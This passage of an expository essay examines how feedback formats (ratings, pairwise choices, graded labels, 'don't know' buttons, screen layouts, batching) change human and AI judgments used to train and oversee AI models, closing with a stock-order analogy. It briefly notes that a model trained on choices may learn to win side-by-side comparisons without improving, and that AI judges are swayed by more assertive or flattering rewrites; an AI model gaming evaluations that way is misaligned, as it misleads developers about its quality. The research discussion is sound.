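Differences between judges cannot explain the model's results, because the same model answered in both formats. But 47.1% of its pairwise results were ties, which means that its choice often depended on which answer came first. Its disagreement rate therefore reflects a good deal of sensitivity to order. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed somewhat less often, at 50%.

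### What people notice in each format

It is less clear which qualities each format favors. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, people rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between answers. The paper's most detailed example suggests the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". One answer was short and broke some of these rules. The other, a long story about an orange, broke nearly all of them. Workers who rated the answers listed the broken rules and gave the short answer a 4 and the story a 2. Two of the three workers who compared the answers preferred the story. One of them explained that it was more of a riddle and that the short answer was "kind of boring in comparison".

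In this example, rating seems to have made people check the answer against the instructions, while comparing made them look for differences between the two answers. The researchers collected such explanations for only 50 instructions, so the explanations illustrate how a conflict can arise but do not establish a general rule. Length did not explain the conflicts, since the chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words.

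Ratings and choices disagreed more often when the answers were close in quality. The average gap between the two answers' ratings was 1.28 points when ratings and choices disagreed, and 1.58 points when they agreed.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which the judge saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The rankings from these ratings disagreed with those from separate ratings 58% of the time. Both formats used the same scale, so replacing a rating with a choice cannot be the only cause of disagreement. Seeing the answers together may matter, as it did with the music dictionaries, although ordinary inconsistency would also produce some of these conflicts.

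### The same people in both formats

Having the same people use both formats avoids comparing different groups. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and gave them conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. For each of 720 conversations, two annotators rated both replies separately from 1 to 5. At another time, with the items in a different order, the same two annotators either chose the better reply and said whether it was a little or much better, or chose neither.

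People's choices matched the order of their own ratings 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, they called a tie in one format but not the other. In the remaining 12%, they rated one reply higher but chose the other. That 12% is close to the share of opposite winners among Bansal and colleagues' workers, but here the same people gave both the ratings and the choices, so differences between people cannot be the cause.

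Two people who both made choices agreed 59% of the time. By this simple measure, a person's ratings predict their choices about as well as another person's choices do. However, the annotators did not repeat either task, so nobody knows how much of the conflict between ratings and choices is the ordinary inconsistency seen in PRISM's repeated ratings.

The experiment gives little support to the usual view that people agree more on choices. On a measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, agreement between annotators was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. Only about a quarter of the items that strongly divided annotators in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats measure related but different things. That may be right, but with only two annotators per item, one careless answer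 can make an item look divisive, so the overlap might be fairly low even if people repeated the task in the same format.

### The test format can change which model wins

If ratings and choices reward different qualities, the format a developer uses to test models can affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers counted a tie as half a win.

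When people judged by choosing, the answers selected by the choice-trained reward model won 45.1% of the time, those selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and randomly selected answers won 33.9%. When people rated each answer separately, the choice-trained model's clear lead disappeared. It improved on random selection by 4.3 percentage points, and the ratings-trained model improved on it by 5. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ratings-trained model was better.

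GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments did reverse the order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different type of reward model:

| Feedback used for training | Win rate when GPT-3.5-Turbo rates | Win rate when GPT-3.5-Turbo chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Choices | 42.0% | 47.3% |

The two reward models also used different training formulas, which could have caused the reversal. To check, the researchers converted the ratings into wins and losses and trained a model on those with the formula used for choices. The ratings-trained model still did better when the judge rated (46% to 42%) and worse when the judge chose (45% to 47.3%), so the difference must have come from the feedback itself. But GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training feedback and the final verdicts, so each reward model may have learned that judge's tendencies in one format.

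A developer who trains a model on choices and tests it only with choices could make the same mistake. The model may have become better, or it may have learned what wins side-by-side comparisons. Testing with both formats would help show which happened.

### When AI judges compare answers

AI models now do much of this judging, and they may react to a format differently than people do. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, acting as judges, would favor an answer for a quality they were told to ignore. The experiments included no human judges.

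In the first, GPT-4 wrote answers to prompts with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 then rewrote the answers to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without breaking any rule. The judges were told to consider only the rules, so the correct verdict on an original and its rewrite was a tie. Judges that scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases. When they saw both together, they called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although a tie was one of the options.

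A second experiment used answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chatbots. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the same three styles, and asked again. The rewritten answer overturned the original preference about 35% of the time in pairwise choices and about 9% of the time when judges scored each answer separately. The three styles had almost equal effects.

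Not all of these reversals were mistakes. The rewriting instructions prohibited changes to the facts, but a more confident or considerate answer to an open-ended question may be better. The low figure for scores could also mean that they miss real differences. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never be swayed by a confident tone, but its scores would be useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

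A further experiment with the formatting rules helps answer this objection. The researchers compared answers that followed every rule with answers that broke one, two or three. When the tone was unchanged, the two largest judges usually identified the better answer, whether they scored the answers or chose between them, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the flawed answer more assertive, the judges' choices became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two rules, but their scores remained about as accurate as before. So the scores were sensitive to broken rules but hard to sway with a confident tone.

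The weakness of pairwise judging can also affect public rankings. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive and had the AI judges rank all the models again. Those models climbed sharply when the judges chose between pairs of answers, but the ranking changed less when they scored each answer separately.

These results are a good reason to use separate scores when an AI judge has to check definite requirements. They are weaker evidence for tasks where tone matters, and they do not show that people are as easily distracted. The study excluded OpenAI's models as judges, and newer, more capable models may behave differently.

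### Reading "slightly better" without assuming equal steps

Developers can combine the formats by asking which answer is better and by how much, for example on a scale from "much worse" through "about equal" to "much better". But a reward model needs numbers, and developers can't tell from the labels how large a difference each one represents.

Developers have often set the number for each label by hand. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it tried requiring the preferred answer's score to exceed the other answer's by an extra margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the label. These margins assume that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better", which the overseers' labels don't guarantee.

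Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the size of the steps from the labels. They use an *ordered-threshold model*, a standard statistical tool for answers that have an order but no fixed distances. It assumes that the labels divide the possible score differences into ranges:

P(answer ≤ k) = σ(τ_k − Δ)

Here Δ is A's score minus B's, and τ_k is the cut-off between label k and the next label up. The formula gives the chance that an overseer picks label k or lower. Subtracting the formula's value for label k−1 gives the chance of picking exactly k.

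Suppose training on seven labels has produced cut-offs at −5, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 5. If A's score is 1.25 points higher than B's, the chance of an answer no higher than "slightly better" is σ(2 − 1.25), or 67.9%. The chance of an answer no higher than "about equal" is σ(0.5 − 1.25), or 32.1%. The chance of exactly "slightly better" is the difference, 35.8%. The other labels work the same way:

| Overseer's label for A | Range of Δ for this label | Chance of this label when Δ = 1.25 |
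|---|---|---|
| Any of the three "worse" labels | Below −0.5 | 14.8% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 17.3% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35.8% |
| Better | 2 to 5 | 29.8% |
| Much better | Above 5 | 2.3% |

"Slightly better" is most likely when Δ, the gap between the scores, is 1.25, the middle of that label's range. Training on the label therefore widens a gap smaller than 1.25 and narrows a larger one. "Better" covers a wider range and pulls the gap towards its middle, 3.5. The target gap rises by 1.25 points from "about equal" to "slightly better", and by 2.25 from "slightly better" to "better". The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats "slightly better" as a win for A, and every win pushes the scores further apart.

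The cut-offs in this example are invented. In practice, training adjusts them along with the scores to make the overseers' labels as likely as possible. If overseers on another project said "slightly better" about everything short of a very large improvement, the upper cut-off might end up at 4 instead of 2. That label would then pull the gap towards 2.25. Training also needs a penalty on large cut-offs, because otherwise a model that fits every label could keep improving its apparent fit by multiplying all its scores and cut-offs by a larger number.

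Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets in which people had compared answers using seven labels. Their best version, in which the cut-offs for "better" and "worse" mirror each other, had the highest average accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons with other versions and three hand-set methods. Learned cut-offs are therefore not always more accurate at picking the better answer, but they did help to predict how strong a preference was. On 448 new answer comparisons, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one label 72.5% of the time. When the researchers instead fitted cut-offs to reward models already trained with hand-set numbers, the best of these was exactly right 16.1% of the time and within one label 48.7% of the time.

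The method also reduced errors on a standard test of reward models to 282, from 433 with ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The average score gap in those errors fell from 3.8 to 0.5 points. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because ordinary training can widen all the score gaps, including those between answers the model ranks correctly.

Learned cut-offs can correct for a rating habit that all overseers share. When the researchers deliberately shifted labels by one level, accuracy hardly changed. But the model learns a single set of cut-offs for everyone, so it cannot correct for differences between people, such as when one person's "slightly better" means the same as another's "much better".

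### Losing the grades after collecting them

Anthropic reduced its eight-point scale to a binary signal before training, and other developers have done much the same. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several other prominent training projects, including OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. All of them asked people for graded comparisons, but their main training formulas reduced the grades to two or three levels. Llama 2 was a partial exception because it used extra margins.

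Reducing graded labels to wins and losses can change which answer wins. Suppose that four overseers call A much better than B, while six call B slightly better than A. B leads by six to four in wins, and the Bradley–Terry model puts B about 0.4 points ahead. With the cut-offs from the example above, the ordered-threshold model fits the original labels best when A is about 0.5 points ahead. Whether A should win depends on whether the overseers mean the same thing by "much" and "slightly", which the developer can't examine after discarding the grades.

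Keeping the grades helps only if the developer uses a method that can learn from them. Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They then tested two methods of using some workers' answers to predict the distribution of the other workers' answers. One method essentially averaged the answers, and the other trained a small neural network to combine them. They repeated the test after converting the same answers to five-point and two-point scales.

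With two-point answers, the network needed about 17 people to match averaging over 18. With five-point answers, it needed about 10, or 44% fewer than averaging, and with all 11 points it needed 54% fewer. One likely reason is that detailed answers let the network learn who is harsh. A mildly negative answer from someone who is usually very negative suggests that other people will be fairly positive. Converting the answers to yes or no removes the information about how negative that person was.

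The savings would probably be smaller in AI training. When the researchers changed the task to predicting which side people would favor, which is closer to what a reward model does, with five-point answers the network needed 29% fewer people. The network also needs extra answers to learn from, which reduces the total saving to 20% in their example with 10,000 questions. Every worker in the study answered every question, whereas developers usually spread the work among many people, which makes it harder to learn each person's habits. The researchers created the shorter scales from the 11-point answers, so the study measures what developers lose by simplifying answers afterwards. People who see only two options might answer differently.

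Extra points on a rating scale sometimes add little because overseers hardly use them. For *IntelliAsk*, a project to train a model to ask good questions about scientific papers, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) first rated questions from 1 to 5 on three qualities, such as whether answering them took real thought. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5. The final version used a yes-or-no rating for each quality.

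That decision made sense if the raters saw each quality as either present or absent. The raters were the researchers, so they probably shared an understanding of what they were looking for. Other people might have used the middle of the scale more. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, where the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, ratings were spread fairly evenly across all five points. Reducing those ratings to yes or no would have discarded far more information. A developer can therefore use a small pilot to see how much of a scale people use before fixing the format for everyone, but not to find out whether two people who both give a 3 mean the same thing.

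## Missing "don't know" options, screen layout and question order

A 3 on a five-point scale can also come from an overseer who has no opinion. If the interface has no "don't know" button, that overseer still has to answer, and the developer will read the 3 as a judgment. Survey researchers have studied such answers since the 1960s. They have also found that people with real opinions answer differently depending on what else is on the screen and which question comes first.

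### Answering without an opinion

Research on non-attitudes began in 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of American voters who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side of a typical issue from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Gradual changes of mind did not explain this, because people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had changed their minds gradually, their 1958 answers would have been the better predictor.

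Converse proposed that some people held fixed opinions and the rest picked a side at random. He tested this on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. The correlation between the two was 0.004. The people who had not switched would be a mix of those with opinions and those who had guessed the same way twice. For this group, his model predicted a correlation of 0.47, and the actual correlation was 0.49. He estimated that fewer than one voter in five had a real opinion on this question.

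Other researchers reanalyzed the same interviews and attributed the varying answers to the questions rather than the voters. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (Pierce and Rose, 1974) argues that people with stable attitudes can still give varying answers, and rejects the idea that only 20–30% of the public had true attitudes. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, finds good evidence that many recorded opinions don't reflect real attitudes, but less evidence that people choose them at random.

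Some of that evidence comes from questions about fictitious or obscure laws. In one survey, a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area took sides on a law that did not exist. In another, more than a quarter of a national sample gave opinions on laws so obscure that almost nobody could have known them. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many people apparently assumed from its name that it was meant to fight inflation, and supported it for that reason. Their answers expressed a real opinion about inflation, but a pollster would have recorded it as an opinion about banking law. An overseer who approves an unfamiliar command because its name contains "clean" may likewise be expressing an opinion about cleaning up rather than about what the command does.

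### Offering "don't know"

The simplest remedy is to let people say they have no opinion. Smith reports an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, in which people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. 4.7% answered "don't know" when the question did not mention that option, compared with 22.4% when it did. So without the option, about 18% of people gave a position they would otherwise have declined to give.

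People who take a position only because there is no "no opinion" option apparently have opinions about as good as everyone else's. If their opinions were worse, leaving the option out should lower the quality of the answers overall. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, found no such drop in nine experiments across three household surveys. They measured quality partly by whether people gave consistent answers over time.

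The "no opinion" option was most popular with people who had less education, put little effort into answering, or answered in secret instead of aloud. People also chose it more often later in a survey. These patterns suggest *satisficing*, which means saving effort by giving an answer that is just good enough. "No opinion" suits satisficing because it requires no thought and is never wrong.

These results persuaded many survey researchers to leave out the "don't know" option. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) accepts that some people use the option to avoid effort, but notes that the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990. *Scale sensitive response behavior* reports that results since then have conflicted, and lists other reasons for choosing "don't know". People may not understand the question or the points on the scale, or they may have a neutral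 or mixed view that none of the other answers fits.

Many people who take no side on a survey question have mixed views. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the people who said "don't know" were torn between the answers rather than lacking an opinion. In the American election survey of 1956, which let people say either "no opinion" or "not sure, it depends", about 34% of those who took no side were torn and 60% had no opinion. A single "don't know" button combines these two groups, even though an overseer who sees strong arguments on both sides of a plan has a lot to tell a developer.

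The case against a "don't know" button is strongest for paid rating work. Raters work alone at a screen, often with hundreds of items to get through, and people in the surveys were most likely to avoid the effort of answering under roughly these conditions. If a developer pays the same for "don't know" as for a considered judgment, raters may choose it often.

Approval prompts are different because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. A survey that loses a real opinion has slightly less data, while an overseer who approves a command they do not understand may lose files. An "I can't tell what this does" button is therefore useful even if some people choose it out of laziness, as long as it stops the command and brings up an explanation or a second reviewer. Lazy overseers would also have little reason to choose it, since pressing "Yes" would still be quicker. The survey experiments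 cannot show how often overseers would use it.

### Why one person gives two answers

When an interface has no "don't know" button, developers can look for empty answers afterwards by checking whether people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose study of repeated ratings came up earlier, sort answers into four categories, each of which calls for a different response. The examples are pairs of scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same reply:

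| Category | Where the answer comes from | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion | A correct answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
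| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of its two answers, or check whether someone takes a similar position on related items. A person with no opinion should answer inconsistently when the same item is repeated, while a person who forms a judgment on the spot should be more sensitive to wording.

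The researchers tried the rewording test on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, using three pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair asked for essentially the same thing in different words. Across the three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

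### No view, or a hard question?

Inconsistency can also mean that the question is hard. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed *PluriHarms* to study disagreement, so many of its questions are hard. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of thousands of requests, from harmless to clearly dangerous, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of that range. A hundred people rated all of them. Disagreement was greatest for requests of medium to high severity, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in self-harm incidents. A thoughtful person could easily rate that request differently on two occasions.

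The three reworded pairs suggest the same conclusion. Only 5% of people rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor requests and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software. Inattentive raters should have been erratic about the bank questions too. More likely, people could easily see that the bank questions were harmless but found the technical ones hard to judge. They may have had an uncertain view of the technical requests or, if they knew nothing about a subject such as reactors, no view at all.

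Converse recognized the same problem. Someone evenly torn between two answers would also answer at random, but should start to lean one way if the proposal became slightly easier or harder to accept, while someone with no opinion should keep guessing. A developer could use this on an overseer who sometimes approves and sometimes refuses the deletion of log files older than 30 days. If the overseer always approves deleting files older than a year and always refuses deleting files older than a day, they have a view, and their cutoff is close to 30 days. If changing the age makes no difference to their answers, they may not know what the files are for.

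Ghafouri and colleagues report that 18.6% of PluriHarms verdicts changed without the highly inconsistent raters, but this figure appears to add together two separate results. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and recorded whether most of them rated a request above 50. Their appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. They also present the 13-point gap between the two halves as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

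The measure of inconsistency can also misclassify careful raters. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers looked at how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. But requests on one theme can range from mild to dangerous, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them can look inconsistent, while someone who marks everything about child safety as extremely harmful will look consistent. This might explain why the "inconsistent" raters gave lower ratings on average, since they may have been the ones who rated mild requests as mild. A developer who removed them could be discarding the judgments that best distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones.

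### Five versions of one screen

Layout can change answers even when people understand the question and have a view. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. Everyone saw the same definitions and could give a tweet both labels. Only the arrangement of the questions differed:

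| Version | Tweets labeled offensive | Tweets labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels and "neither" on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

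The share of tweets labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth version than in the first (33.5% compared with 26.8%). The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People may have ticked one box and moved on, even though they could tick two, or seeing the labels together may have made them concentrate on the difference between them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The researchers suspect that developers use the single screen most often, because it needs the fewest clicks.

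Question order also affected the labels. When people went through all the tweets once for each label, they applied the second label less often than people who started with it. Boredom is a plausible cause, but Kern and colleagues did not test for it. They also describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

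These differences carried over to AI models. The researchers trained separate copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each version and tested them on new tweets with labels from all five versions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of offensive tweets a model flags and the share of other tweets it leaves unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. For offensive language, scores ranged from 0.772 for models trained on the single-screen labels to 0.802 for those trained on labels from the third version. The gap is modest, but the single-screen models also agreed less with the others about which tweets were offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.68–0.75 against the other models, which scored 0.86–0.90 among themselves.

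Models also generally scored lower on offensive language and higher on hate speech when the researchers graded them against test labels collected on a single screen. A developer could therefore see a model's score rise or fall because another team had used a different screen layout to label the test data. No version was clearly the best, and there was no independent record of which tweets were really hateful.

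### Twelve versions for seven AI models

Many developers now use AI models, which do not get bored, for this kind of labeling. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and several from the Llama and Mistral families. They tested 12 designs that varied in three ways. A model labeled offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, in one request with offensive language first, or in one request with hate speech first. It received one tweet or six at a time, and it gave labels either alone or with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Each model went through every design three times.

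The study distinguishes *reliability*, whether a model gives the same labels when researchers repeat the same design, from *sensitivity*, how much the labels change when researchers switch to another reasonable design. It measures both with kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when researchers repeated a design and 0.76 when they changed it.

To interpret these kappas, suppose a model labels 30% of tweets as hate speech each time. Two sets of random labels with that frequency would agree on 58% of tweets (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A kappa of 0.91 means that the model's agreement with itself is 91% of the way from 58% to full agreement, so about 4 tweets in 100 change label. With a kappa of 0.76, about 10 in 100 do. The researchers compared designs using each model's majority label from three runs, which should have removed much of the random variation between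 runs, so most of the extra changes must come from the design.

Changes in single labels did not cancel out over 3,000 tweets. The share of tweets labeled as offensive language typically differed from its average across designs by 5.60 percentage points (the standard deviation), and the share labeled as hate speech by 5.72. For the people in the five-version experiment, the corresponding figures were 3.31 and 2.70 percentage points.

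The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody asked those people for confidence scores. Across the six designs without those scores, the models' figures were 463 and 513, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones. Even these ratios may exaggerate the difference between a model and a person. Each human figure averages about 180 people per version, so individual reactions to a layout can cancel out. The AI figures include each model's own reactions, which often went in opposite directions. Giving the models six tweets at once made three of them label more tweets as hate speech and four label fewer. It cut the share of tweets that the smallest Llama model labeled offensive by 20 percentage points and barely affected GPT-5.4. Human tests are also a poor guide to how a model will react. Putting both labels in one task made people apply the offensive label about 6 points less often, but the models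 applied it more often on average when that label came first.

An AI overseer with no "don't know" button could still report low confidence when it has no clear view. However, asking for confidence changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points on average. Showing six tweets at once also lowered the average confidence for offensive language by 6.6 points, although the tweets were the same. The scores were still useful for finding unstable labels. When a tweet whose label changed between designs was compared with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 had given the first lower confidence about 93% of the time. For the smallest Llama model, the figure was about 70%. A developer could use the scores to send doubtful cases to a person, but they would not show which way a design had shifted the total.

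Offensive language and hate speech are matters of judgment, and models may be more consistent on tasks with a definite answer. The researchers also kept the wording of the definitions fixed and did not test Claude or Gemini, so the experiment leaves out some variation a developer would face.

### Repeating a question does not test its format

The usual quality check is to ask raters the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of the items, spaced well apart, which would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. This is a cheap way to find unreliable raters, but it can't detect a format effect, because the format influences both answers in the same way. If Kern and colleagues had only run the single-screen version twice, they would probably have found about 27% hate speech both times. The matching results would have looked reassuring, and they would have had no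 way to tell from the data that another layout produces 33.5%.

Collecting more data in the same format does not help either. With 3,000 tweets, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for the share of offensive tweets. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the margin grows to 12.8 points when it includes variation between runs, designs and models. More tweets would reduce only the 1.5-point margin, giving the developer a very precise estimate for just one model and one design.

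The minimum test is to present the same items in two reasonable designs and compare the answers. For an AI overseer, this means running the same model on both designs and repeating the comparison for every model the developer might use. For people, it means randomly assigning them to the designs and allowing for their ordinary inconsistency. Two designs can reveal a format effect but not its full range, so it matters which design choices are varied. Reiter and colleagues recommend testing choices that could move the boundary between labels. Batching is especially important to test because it cuts the cost of labeling by about 76%, which makes it tempting to use without checking.

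A format effect matters less when a developer only wants to compare two models or two months, because the same design may shift both results equally. But it may also shift them differently, as the batches of six did. Kern and colleagues suggest collecting labels in several layouts, so that a model does not learn the quirks of one. Mixing layouts makes their effect visible and keeps any single one from dominating, but it does not correct a flaw they all share. If every version lacks a "don't know" button, for example, guesses will still count as opinions.

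## Order types in trading: how the form of an instruction shapes the record

Comparing two designs can reveal a format effect, but not what the overseers wanted done. Stock trading offers another kind of evidence. A client instructs a broker by choosing an *order type*, one of a few standard instructions. The broker records each instruction and any trade that follows, and the exchange records prices throughout the day, so researchers can estimate how the same shares would have traded under a different instruction.

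But many studies of investors use only the trades. Economists have disagreed for decades over what can be inferred about investors from those trades, and the answer depends partly on the order type. The dispute is relevant to AI oversight because developers also infer what people want from records of constrained answers.

### Orders as rules

An order is a rule that the broker follows without going back to the client. The table describes five common orders for a client who paid $100 a share and wants to sell. Most of the definitions come from a 2011 *Investor Bulletin* on trading basics by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. The definition of marketable limit orders comes from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

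| Order type | Rule | What the client can express | What stays unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market order | Sell now at the best available price | The wish to sell immediately | The lowest acceptable price |
| Limit order at $105 | Sell only at $105 or more | A minimum price | How much the client wants to sell, and whether $105 would still be acceptable after good news |
| Marketable limit order | Sell at or above a minimum that is no higher than the best price a buyer is already offering, so the order usually executes at once | The wish to sell immediately, with some protection on price | Whether the client would take slightly less to get the sale done |
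| Stop order at $95 | If the price falls to $95, sell at the best available price | A point at which to give up on the share | The lowest acceptable price after that, and whether a brief dip should count |
| Good-till-canceled order | Keep the order open until it executes or the client cancels it, within any time limit the broker sets | That the instruction has no deadline | Whether the client still means it weeks later |

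"Good-till-canceled" is an instruction about timing, so the client attaches it to an order, usually a limit order. Without it, an order normally expires at the end of the trading day.

These rules respond only to prices and time. A client who wants to sell if the company loses its biggest customer has to watch the news or choose a price as a rough substitute. Someone who later sees a sale at $95 can't tell whether the client was worried about the customer or just needed cash.

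### The record of an investor with no opinion

Suppose an investor buys one share in each of ten companies at $100 each and has no opinion about any of them. To avoid watching the market, the investor places a good-till-canceled order to sell each share at $105. One day a few weeks later, four of the shares reach $105 and sell. Two others end the day at $102, and the other four fall to $95.

This investor appears to have the *disposition effect*, a tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones. Kaustia (2018), in *Disposition Effect*, a review of the research, describes the usual way to measure it, which the economist Terrance Odean developed in 1998. Whenever an investor sells something, the researcher also counts the shares that the investor could have sold but kept. Those worth more than their purchase price are "paper gains", and those worth less are "paper losses". The researcher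 then compares two proportions:

Proportion of gains realized = gains sold / (gains sold + paper gains)

Proportion of losses realized = losses sold / (losses sold + paper losses)

If the first is larger, the investor sells winners more readily than losers. The table applies this measure under different instructions, with the same ten shares and the same lack of opinion. The stop-order figures are based on the four falling shares reaching $95 for the first time that day.

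| Instruction | Gains realized | Losses realized | Apparent behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit order on every share at $105 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | Sells winners and keeps losers |
| Market orders for four shares picked at random (average result) | 2.4 of 6 (40%) | 1.6 of 4 (40%) | No tendency either way |
| A stop order on every share at $95 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | Sells losers and keeps winners |

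The investor with limit orders also looks skilled, because every completed trade made 5%. An order to buy at $95 executes only after the price has fallen, so someone who uses limit orders for both buying and selling falsely appears to be a *contrarian*, who deliberately buys falling shares and sells rising ones.

### Skill, psychology or limit orders?

Real trading records contain milder versions of these patterns. In 1978, Schlarbaum, Lewellen and Lease published a study of 2,500 customers of a US brokerage firm. The customers' completed trades beat the market by 5% a year, and about 60% of them made a profit. The researchers concluded that the customers were good at picking shares. But they counted only shares that customers had bought and later sold, so a customer who sold one winner and kept nine losers would have had a perfect record.

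Shefrin and Statman proposed in 1985 that investors put off selling at a loss because they dislike admitting a mistake. Odean tested the idea on 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker and found that investors sold 14.8% of their available gains and 9.8% of their available losses. He also checked whether they were selling part of a holding that had grown too large, and Kaustia reports that leaving out partial sales made essentially no difference. That check can't rule out an effect of limit orders, though, because a limit order can sell a whole holding.

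In *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, Linnainmaa (2010) examined that question using simulations and the trading records of all individual investors in Finland. Individual investors lose money around companies' earnings announcements, earn poor returns after their trades, trade against recent price movements and show the disposition effect. Linnainmaa found that their use of limit orders explained these patterns "in large part".

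An earlier study of the Finnish market found a strong disposition effect after controlling for factors including past returns, portfolio size and market conditions. None of those controls separates a sale that an investor decided on that day from one that an old limit order triggered, and both appear in the data as sales at a gain.

Linnainmaa gives two reasons why limit orders produce these patterns. First, the orders depend on price, as in the example with ten shares. Second, they are exposed to *adverse selection*. An open limit order is an offer to everyone else in the market, and other traders tend to accept it when it is a bad deal for the person who made it.

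Suppose a share trades at $100 and an investor has an open order to buy at $95. The company is about to make an announcement that will raise the share's value to $120 or cut it to $80, with equal chances. If the news is good, nobody will sell to the investor at $95. If it is bad, faster traders will sell at $95 before the investor can cancel, leaving the investor with a share worth $80. The order would make $5 on average if it always executed, because the share is worth $100 on average. But it executes only when the news is bad, so the investor loses $15.

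A record of such trades would make the investor look bad at judging companies, even if the investor had picked the companies at random. Sell orders have the same problem, since good news can lift a share to $120 moments after an open order has sold it for $105. Some limit orders execute on ordinary price swings that soon reverse, so not every limit order is a mistake. The cost depends on how often news caused the price movement.

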